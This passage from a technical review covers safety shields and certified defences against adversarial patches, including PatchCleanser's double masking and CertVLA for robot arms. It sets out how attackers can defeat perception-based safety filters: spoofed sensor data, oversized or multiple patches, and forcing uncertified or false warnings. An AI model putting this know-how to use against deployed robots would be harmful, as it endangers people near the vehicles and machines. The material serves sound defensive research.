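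The paper does prove a bound for robots with perfect perception. If every permitted action has a risk of at most λ and the robot never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is at most

> *1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ*.

At the strictest setting tested, with λ at 10%, the bound on the risk over 30 steps is 95.8%, so a small risk at each step can still leave almost no assurance over a long run.

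### Interval POMDP shielding

Conformal shielding also treats each image separately, although the robot's earlier positions and moves greatly narrow down where it can be now. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a shield that uses this history. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that cannot see its true state directly.

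The method begins by counting the network's mistakes in each state. Suppose the network reports lane 3 for 20 of 1,000 images taken in lane 2. The observed error rate is 2%, but with a sample of this size, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. The researchers calculate such an interval for every combination of true state and reported state.

While the robot is moving, the shield tracks the probability of each state, given every report and action so far. Because the error rates are ranges, these probabilities are ranges too. The shield allows an action only if its probability of being safe is at least a threshold β throughout the range.

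In a two-state example from the paper, the probability of state 1 starts between 40% and 60%. A report that is more common in state 1 raises it to between 54% and 87%. The shield would then allow an action that is safe only in state 1 if β were 50%, but not if β were 60%.

This is more permissive than requiring safety in every consistent state, because a state with a probability of one in ten thousand need not block a useful action. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. With a confidence level that the designer chooses, a run of *H* steps stays safe with probability at least

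> *(β × γ)ᴴ*,

where γ is the minimum probability that an action from the ordinary shield keeps the system in a safe state. In the tests, γ was 1. With β at 95%, the guarantee for 20 steps of taxiing is only 35.8%. The simulated aircraft did better than that, avoiding failure in 66% to 73% of runs at this setting.

Scarbro and Mangal used four test environments, with 200 runs for each combination of settings:

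- an aircraft taxiing task with 16 states and 16 possible reports, based on errors from a real perception network;
- a grid with obstacles, which has 50 states but only three possible reports;
- a pole that the agent has to balance on a cart, with 82 states and 82 reports;
- a second grid of the same size as the first, on which the agent also has to refuel, with 344 states (because the fuel level counts too) and 29 reports.

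They compared the new shield with simpler ones, including a shield by Carr and colleagues that considers every state still possible given the robot's history, however unlikely. The table gives results for the first two environments in the paper's adversarial condition, in which a program searched for the pattern of error rates, within the learned intervals, that caused the most failures. Each shield uses the setting at which it failed least.

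| What the shield considers | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: completed | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck | Obstacles: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Every state still possible | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| One estimate of the probabilities | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% | 12% | 56.5% | 31.5% |
| The full range of probabilities | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% | 7.5% | 78.5% | 14% |

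The strict rule prevented nearly all failures but completed no runs, as the lane example suggests. Using the full range of probabilities reduced failures compared with a single estimate but left more runs stuck. The difference on the obstacle grid is small enough to be due to chance. In another taxiing test, with intervals of different widths, this reduction in failures nearly disappeared. At their best settings, the full-range shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, compared with 29.5% and 0.5% for the single-estimate shield.

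The full-range shield was also too slow for the two larger environments. A faster version examines only a sample of the possible probabilities, but it loses the guarantee. On the balancing task, where a report almost identifies the state, the agent completed at least 97% of runs with every shield the researchers could test, so the added complexity was unnecessary.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with conformal shielding on a taxiing task with simulated perception data. With error rates drawn at random from the intervals, the conformal shield with 99.5% sets failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The full-range shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With 95% sets, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs.

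### Why a chosen attack escapes the statistics

Both methods estimate how often the network is wrong under ordinary conditions. In conformal prediction, a 95% guarantee is an average over images like those used for calibration. An attacker can search for one of the 5% of images whose predicted set omits the true state, or create an image unlike any used for calibration, and show it to the robot at every step. The predicted sets might then never contain the true state, even though they still contain it for 95% of ordinary images. Raising the guarantee to 99.5% doesn't solve this, because it would still apply only to ordinary images.

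The interval method gives a somewhat stronger guarantee, which holds for any error rates within the intervals, even if they change at every step. In the lane example, it covers an attacker who can raise the error rate from 2% to 3%, but not a patch that makes the network output lane 3 nine times out of ten.

More calibration data would not help against an attack. If the network made 200 errors in 10,000 images, the interval for its error rate would shrink to about 1.7% to 2.3%. The interval would then be a more accurate estimate of ordinary errors, but an attack would need a smaller increase to push the error rate above it.

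Researchers could include attacked images in the calibration data. The guarantee would then also cover attacks drawn from the same source, but an attacker who knew this could use a different source.

### A hard limit on the alteration

A worst-case guarantee begins with what the attacker is able to change, not with how often errors occur. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, assume that the attacker can alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. Whatever image arrives, the original must then be within ε of it. Software for verifying neural networks calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the network could produce from any such original. After adding the network's ordinary error *e*, this gives

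> *S(o) = [lowest estimate − e, highest estimate + e]*.

If both limits hold, the real state is in this set whatever alteration the attacker chooses, even an unforeseen one. The filter keeps the proposed steering angle if it is safe in every state in the set. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the angle whose worst-case outcome is best.

The researchers tested this on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. The attacker knew the network and could change each pixel by up to 0.021, about 2% of the full range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. From the same starting point, the attack drove the aircraft off the runway without the filter but not with it. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for a new command every tenth of a second, though the images were only 8 by 16 pixels.

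The aircraft could steer at any angle up to 12 degrees left or right, rather than choosing from a short menu. But when the filter has to take over near the edge of safety, the proof relies on steering fully left or fully right, so a menu that included both should support much the same argument.

The guarantee can hold even when no steering angle is provably safe in every state in the set. The proof requires that steering in one direction makes the aircraft safer in every state in the set that is near the edge of safety. If the aircraft is somewhere near the right-hand edge of the runway, for example, steering left helps whatever its exact position. The robot with the lava pool has no such direction, because left is fatal in lane 1 and right is fatal in lane 2. The aircraft would have the same problem if the attack meant it could be at either edge of the runway. The system therefore has to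 check during operation that the set is small enough for the proof to apply.

The limit on each pixel also leaves out many physical attacks. A sticker can change a few pixels by far more than 2%, and certificates designed for patches, covered in the next section, use a different limit. The guarantee depends partly on calibration, because the researchers determine the ordinary error *e* by testing the trained network. If fog or a new runway caused a larger error, the real state could fall outside *S(o)* without any attack.

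### What "robust" covers

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) deals with uncertainty about what an action will do, so "robust" in the title of a shielding paper does not necessarily refer to perception. The method uses many observed examples of each action to calculate an interval for the probability of each outcome. The shield must keep the system safe enough even if an imaginary adversary chooses the worst probabilities within those intervals.

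In the lane example, the chance that the robot slips into a neighbouring lane when it steers might be uncertain, somewhere between 1% and 4%. The shield protects against the worst rate in that range, but it still receives the robot's true lane. A false camera reading would make it fail just as it did the ordinary shield.

In tests on media streaming, a grid with bombs and versions of Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields based on a single best estimate of the probabilities often failed to meet that level when there were few examples to learn from.

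### Shields under deliberate attack

Neither the conformal study nor the interval study tested its shield on deliberately altered images. The "adversarial" condition in the interval study changed error rates only within the range that the shield allowed for. GUARDIAN was tested against a deliberate attack on camera images, and a few other studies have tested filters with false sensor data.

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) is an early study of a learned detector that switched control to a safer policy when it detected danger. The defence succeeded against 82.6% to 100% of attacks, depending on the simulated task. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, such as when a robot was already falling forward too fast to recover. The researchers could not guarantee the detector's accuracy because they had trained it only on attacks they had already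 found.

Without a shield, an agent trained to respect safety limits can still choose an unsafe action. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks that caused safety violations by altering the observations of such agents. Training the agents on attacked observations gave inconsistent protection.

An attacker can also target the filter itself. Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, call a filter "deactivated" when it permits an action that would be safe in the estimated state but is unsafe in the real one. In a simulation, false sensor data deactivated a filter, and a pendulum left its safe range. The filter applied its rule correctly throughout, as did the shield that was given the wrong lane.

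A second source of information can help a shield block unsafe actions when one sensor is under attack. In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), the filter kept a drone with two sensor units out of unsafe regions while one unit was under attack. This works only if the same attack cannot mislead both units. For example, a follow-me drone could use a camera and a rangefinder.

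## Certified defences against patches

The runway filter GUARDIAN, described in the previous section, addresses attacks that can change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels completely. *Certified robustness* against patches is a proof that whatever an attacker puts in one small region, anywhere in the image, the system's answer stays the same. This is the closest thing to a triggering guarantee for a camera model, because the patch cannot trigger a different action without changing the answer.

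Let *x* be an unaltered image with the correct label *y*, and let *B(x)* contain every image an attacker can make from *x* by replacing the contents of one square up to a stated size. A defended classifier *D* is certified on *x* if

> *D(x′) = y* for every *x′* in *B(x)*.

The proof covers only that image. The same stop sign seen from a metre closer produces another image, which needs its own certificate.

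### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) showed how to obtain such proofs with almost any image classifier. The defence covers part of the picture with a blank mask and runs the classifier again. If the mask hides the whole patch, the attacker can't influence the result. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence uses a set of masks arranged so that every possible patch fits inside at least one.

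The default set has 36 masks in a 6 × 6 grid. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of the area), each mask has to be 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify one copy of the image for each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose answer differs from the most common one, and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, return it.
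3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the most common answer.

The condition for a certificate concerns the unaltered image. With *F* as the ordinary classifier and *M* now standing for the set of masks, the condition is

> *F(x with m₁ and m₂ applied) = y* for every *m₁* and *m₂* in *M*.

The two masks may be the same one, so the condition includes each mask used alone. With 36 masks, there are 36 single masks and 630 pairs, or 666 copies to classify.

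To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask, *m\**, hides it completely. A copy with *m\** applied looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so the classifier answers *y*, whatever second mask is added. A wrong answer then cannot come out of any step:

- **Step 1:** The copy with *m\** gets the answer *y*, so the copies cannot all agree on a wrong answer.
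- **Step 2:** The defence tests each minority answer with every second mask, including *m\**. Adding *m\** changes a wrong answer to *y*, so the defence rejects it.
- **Step 3:** If the most common answer were wrong, the copy with *m\** would be in the minority. No second mask would change its answer, so step 2 would already have returned *y*.

The defence always returns some answer, so it must return *y*.

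### Four masks and a stop sign

In a made-up example, a picture of a stop sign is eight columns wide, and a patch can cover any two neighbouring columns. Four masks cover columns 1–3 (A), 3–5 (B), 5–7 (C) and 6–8 (D), so every possible patch fits inside at least one mask. The classifier reads the unaltered sign as "stop" under all ten combinations of one or two masks, so the image has a certificate.

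The attacker puts a patch on columns 3 and 4, which only mask B hides completely. The patch makes the classifier output "80" when fully visible and "give way" when mask A covers half of it.

| First mask | Answer | Answers after adding A, B, C and D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Give way | Give way, **stop**, give way, give way | Rejected |
| B | Stop | Stop, stop, stop, stop | Returned |
| C | 80 | Not tested, because "80" is the most common answer | |
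| D | 80 | Not tested, for the same reason | |

The defence returns "stop", although three of the four first-round answers were wrong. A simple majority vote would have returned "80".

### Accuracy and computing cost

*Certified accuracy* is the share of labelled test images on which the defence is provably correct against every allowed patch. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser's best version achieved 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image, up from 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence.

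The default version took about 0.67 seconds per image on one graphics card. With fewer masks it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. A camera that delivers 20 frames per second leaves only 0.05 seconds to process each one.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure since then, 75.5% certified accuracy, with 84.5% accuracy on unaltered images, for the same patch size. It uses one round of masking and ensures that six masks hide any patch. Its theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the final vote is correct. When the classifier's answers on the masked copies disagree, the published rule returns a label that appears exactly six times. An attacker who caused exactly six copies to be classified as "80" could therefore succeed even if all the others were classified as "stop". The 75.5% figure is not a guaranteed minimum unless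 a further proof rules this out.

CertMask also needs more computation than the paper's emphasis on scaling suggests. Its work grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for this test, more than the 666 different masked copies PatchCleanser could ever need.

Apart from CertMask, progress on ImageNet looks modest. Lyu and colleagues cite 64.9% for the strongest earlier defence of this type. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.4% from its rerun of PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser.

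Better training has made more difference for road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser with two ordinary classifiers and a 2.4% patch, and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. Training the classifiers to handle masks raised those figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Training cannot help when a mask hides the first digit of a speed limit, because no classifier can then tell 30 from 80.

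### Certificates for images that may already be altered

All these figures come from labelled images that researchers know to be unaltered. A car on the road has no labels and no way to check whether its camera image contains a patch. PatchCleanser can still correct the answer, but it cannot indicate whether the guarantee applies to that image.

Running the certificate check on the incoming image doesn't solve this. If a patch has changed the classifier's answer, the classifier will give a different answer for the copy in which a mask hides the patch, and the check will fail. An attacker can therefore prevent the car from ever getting a certificate.

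MRCert avoids this by applying up to four masks at once. It can certify an image that already contains a patch, but not often. For 38.7% of ImageNet images, it guarantees a correct answer and a certificate for every version with a patch covering 0.5% of the picture. With a 2% patch, the share falls to 15.6%. Processing the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

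A system could use certificates issued during operation to decide whether to act on a reading. For example, a car could speed up for an "80" sign only when that reading is certified. But the certificate would prove only that a patch had not changed the reading, so a sign that the classifier misreads even without a patch could still be certified. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns of this problem for certificates in general.

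### Protecting only the dangerous answer

Some menus have only one dangerous option. If a delivery drone can either release a parcel or carry it home, releasing it over a crowd may injure someone, while carrying it home is usually just a nuisance. The drone therefore needs protection only against patches that cause it to release the parcel wrongly. *One-sided certification* covers errors in one direction, which is easier than covering both.

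*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) does this for a single "sensitive" class. For the drone, that class would be "not safe to release". The network turns the image into a list of features *z* and gives it a score *g(z)*, and a positive score means the sensitive class. The function *g* is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it never falls below a straight line that touches it. If the slope at *z* has size *k*, then for any other features *z′*,

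> *g(z′) ≥ g(z) − k × (distance from z to z′)*.

With a score of 6 and a slope of 2, the answer stays "not safe to release" for any change in the features smaller than 3. Checking this takes almost no extra computing. The line gives no upper limit on the score, so the answer "safe to release" has no such protection. The method assumes a limit on the overall size of the change to the image and does not cover patches.

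Masks can provide a similar one-sided guarantee against patches. Suppose the drone releases the parcel only if it classifies the place as safe in all 36 masked copies. If it classifies the place as unsafe in every masked copy of the unaltered image, no patch can cause a release, because one mask always hides the patch. This check needs 36 copies instead of 666. However, an attacker can block a proper release by changing the classification of a single copy.

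That weakness matters when failing to act is also harmful. The table applies different rules to the invented car from the first section, with harm scored from 0 to 100. The car keeps its speed unless the rule changes it, and each image is assumed to meet the condition for its rule's guarantee.

| Rule | Worst harm on a clear road | Worst harm with a pedestrian ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only if all copies show a pedestrian | 0 | 100 |
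| Stop if any copy shows a pedestrian | 30 | 0 |
| Stop if all do, slow down if they disagree | 1 | 60 |
| PatchCleanser's two rounds | 0 | 0 |

The rule that slows the car when the copies disagree is a form of *certified detection*, which guarantees either a correct answer or a warning. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which certified 69.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. Their own method, HiCert, also warns when the classifier has low confidence in a masked copy. At one setting it certified 82.0% of the images, almost all of the 82.5% that the classifier classifies correctly.

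But HiCert then issued false warnings for 48.6% of the unaltered images that the classifier had labelled correctly. That rate might be acceptable at a checkpoint with human inspectors, but a car that slowed down for every warning would be a hazard. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that the right kind of detection guarantee depends on whether false alarms or missed attacks do more harm. An attacker can also cause warnings on purpose, just as they can trigger a shield's fallback. *CrossCert* (2024) addresses this by certifying, for some images, that a patch can neither change the label nor set off a warning.

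### Finding objects and moving a robot arm

Certificates also exist for the object detectors that find pedestrians and signs in a wide scene. *DetectorGuard* (2021) presented the first provable defence of such detectors against patches that hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the patch's size and shape in advance. These guarantees are also one-sided, since they can ensure that the car detects a real pedestrian but not that it ignores a false one.

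Distant objects are a particular problem because a mask can hide them completely. A mask 64 pixels wide can cover a pedestrian who is 40 pixels tall, and the classifier then correctly labels the masked image as an empty road. PatchCleanser's condition fails for such an image, even though a fast car would need to start braking at that distance.

Certificates are also beginning to cover sequences of decisions. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts double masking to the vision-language-action models that control robot arms. Two masked images rarely produce exactly the same movement, so CertVLA accepts small differences. It calculates a movement with one mask applied, adds each of the other masks in turn, and accepts the movement only if none changes it by more than a set tolerance. One of the added masks hides the patch, so the accepted movement must be close to one the attacker did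 not influence. The whole run gets a certificate if every decision passes.

In simulation with patches, a version of OpenVLA completed 94% of its tasks, all with certificates. The model π0.5 completed about 91%, but only 76.5% with a certificate. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, ten trials under each condition gave these results:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 9 of 10 |
| Patch, no defence | 4 of 10 |
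| Patch, with CertVLA | 6 of 10, of which 3 had certificates |

The difference between four and six successes could easily be due to chance. The certificate proves only that each movement was close to one calculated without the patch. The movement calculated without the patch could itself be wrong, and even a small difference from it could knock over a glass. CertVLA guarantees task success only by also assuming that every run of such movements completes the task.

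A conformal method like those in the previous section sets the tolerance from unattacked runs. At the setting used for the main results, it guarantees only that at least half of new unattacked runs will pass. A looser tolerance would let more runs pass but allow larger errors. Certifying a single decision with 64 masks, as in one set of tests, also requires running the robot's model more than 60 times.

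### Attacks outside the proof

A patch certificate holds for any content inside the patch, so an attacker cannot defeat it with a new pattern. The attacker has to violate one of the certificate's assumptions instead.

**Larger patches.** PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 62.1% for a patch 32 pixels wide to 46.1% at 64 pixels and 20.5% at 112, even with masks of the right size. If the masks are too small for the patch, there is no guarantee. The limit applies to the patch's size in the image, so a patch that just meets a 32-pixel limit at 20 metres is 64 pixels wide at 10 metres, twice the limit. If a 75-centimetre stop sign fills the image, a patch covering 2% of the image is a square about 11 centimetres wide.

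A single mask cannot hide two patches that are far apart. PatchCleanser can use pairs of masks instead, but the certificate then requires the classifier to be right with four masks applied at once. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against one 2% patch.

Sign-recognition software usually classifies a close-up of the sign. If the whole sign is the attacker's poster, a mask cannot reveal any unaltered part of it. Projected light can change a large part of the scene, and phantom signs have no unaltered part either.

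The proof covers a printed command if the command fits within the size limit and the image meets the condition. A large placard exceeds the limit. If a robot has to read its surroundings, its images may fail the condition even without an attack, because the masks hide words it needs.

A certificate for one image doesn't limit what happens over a sequence of frames. One frame without a certificate can be enough to put a false sign into a car's memory, and a certificate for the current frame doesn't rule out errors already in a drone tracker's template.

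### Why certified accuracy is not a safety rate

A device that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. The table shows how many of those would lack a certificate if the device's images were like those in a test.

| Certified accuracy | Decisions per hour without a certificate |
|---|---|
| 62.1% (PatchCleanser on ImageNet) | 13,644 |
| 96.6% (HiCert on road signs, strictest setting) | 1,224 |
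| 99.9% (hypothetical) | 36 |

If the images were independent, the device would need a certified accuracy of about 99.99997% to have a 99% chance of making no uncertified decisions in an hour. Tests of the usual size cannot establish this. Even if all 50,000 images in a test were certified, the true uncertified share could still be as high as 0.006% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about two decisions an hour.

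Images from a moving camera are not independent, and an attacker can choose where to put a patch. Suppose a car passes ten junctions, and its images are always certified at nine of them and never at the tenth. Its certified accuracy is 90%, but the car has no guarantee against a patch at the tenth junction.

The figure can also overstate the danger, because an attacker can't necessarily exploit an image that lacks a certificate. In the stop-sign example, suppose the classifier misread the unaltered sign only when masks A and D were both applied. The image would lose its certificate, but the patch on columns 3 and 4 would still fail, because mask B would recover the right answer as before. An attacker would need a patch near one edge that also made the classifier give the same wrong answer for most of the other copies, and such a patch might not exist.

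The traffic-sign study found a wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under actual attack. With ordinary classifiers, PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs, but it read 72.8% and 74.6% correctly when the researchers added real adversarial patches. They had designed those patches against the undefended classifiers, so patches designed to defeat PatchCleanser would probably have done more damage.

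The tests of HiCert also included attacks on the simpler detection method. On road signs, that method failed to certify about a quarter of the images even with the smallest patch tested. The attack succeeded on 6.8% to 18.8% of the images, depending on patch size, so it failed on many of the uncertified ones. On ImageNet, the method failed to certify 30.7% of the images with the smallest patch, and the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size. The attack therefore succeeded on most of the uncertified ImageNet images, and a stronger one might have succeeded on some of the rest.
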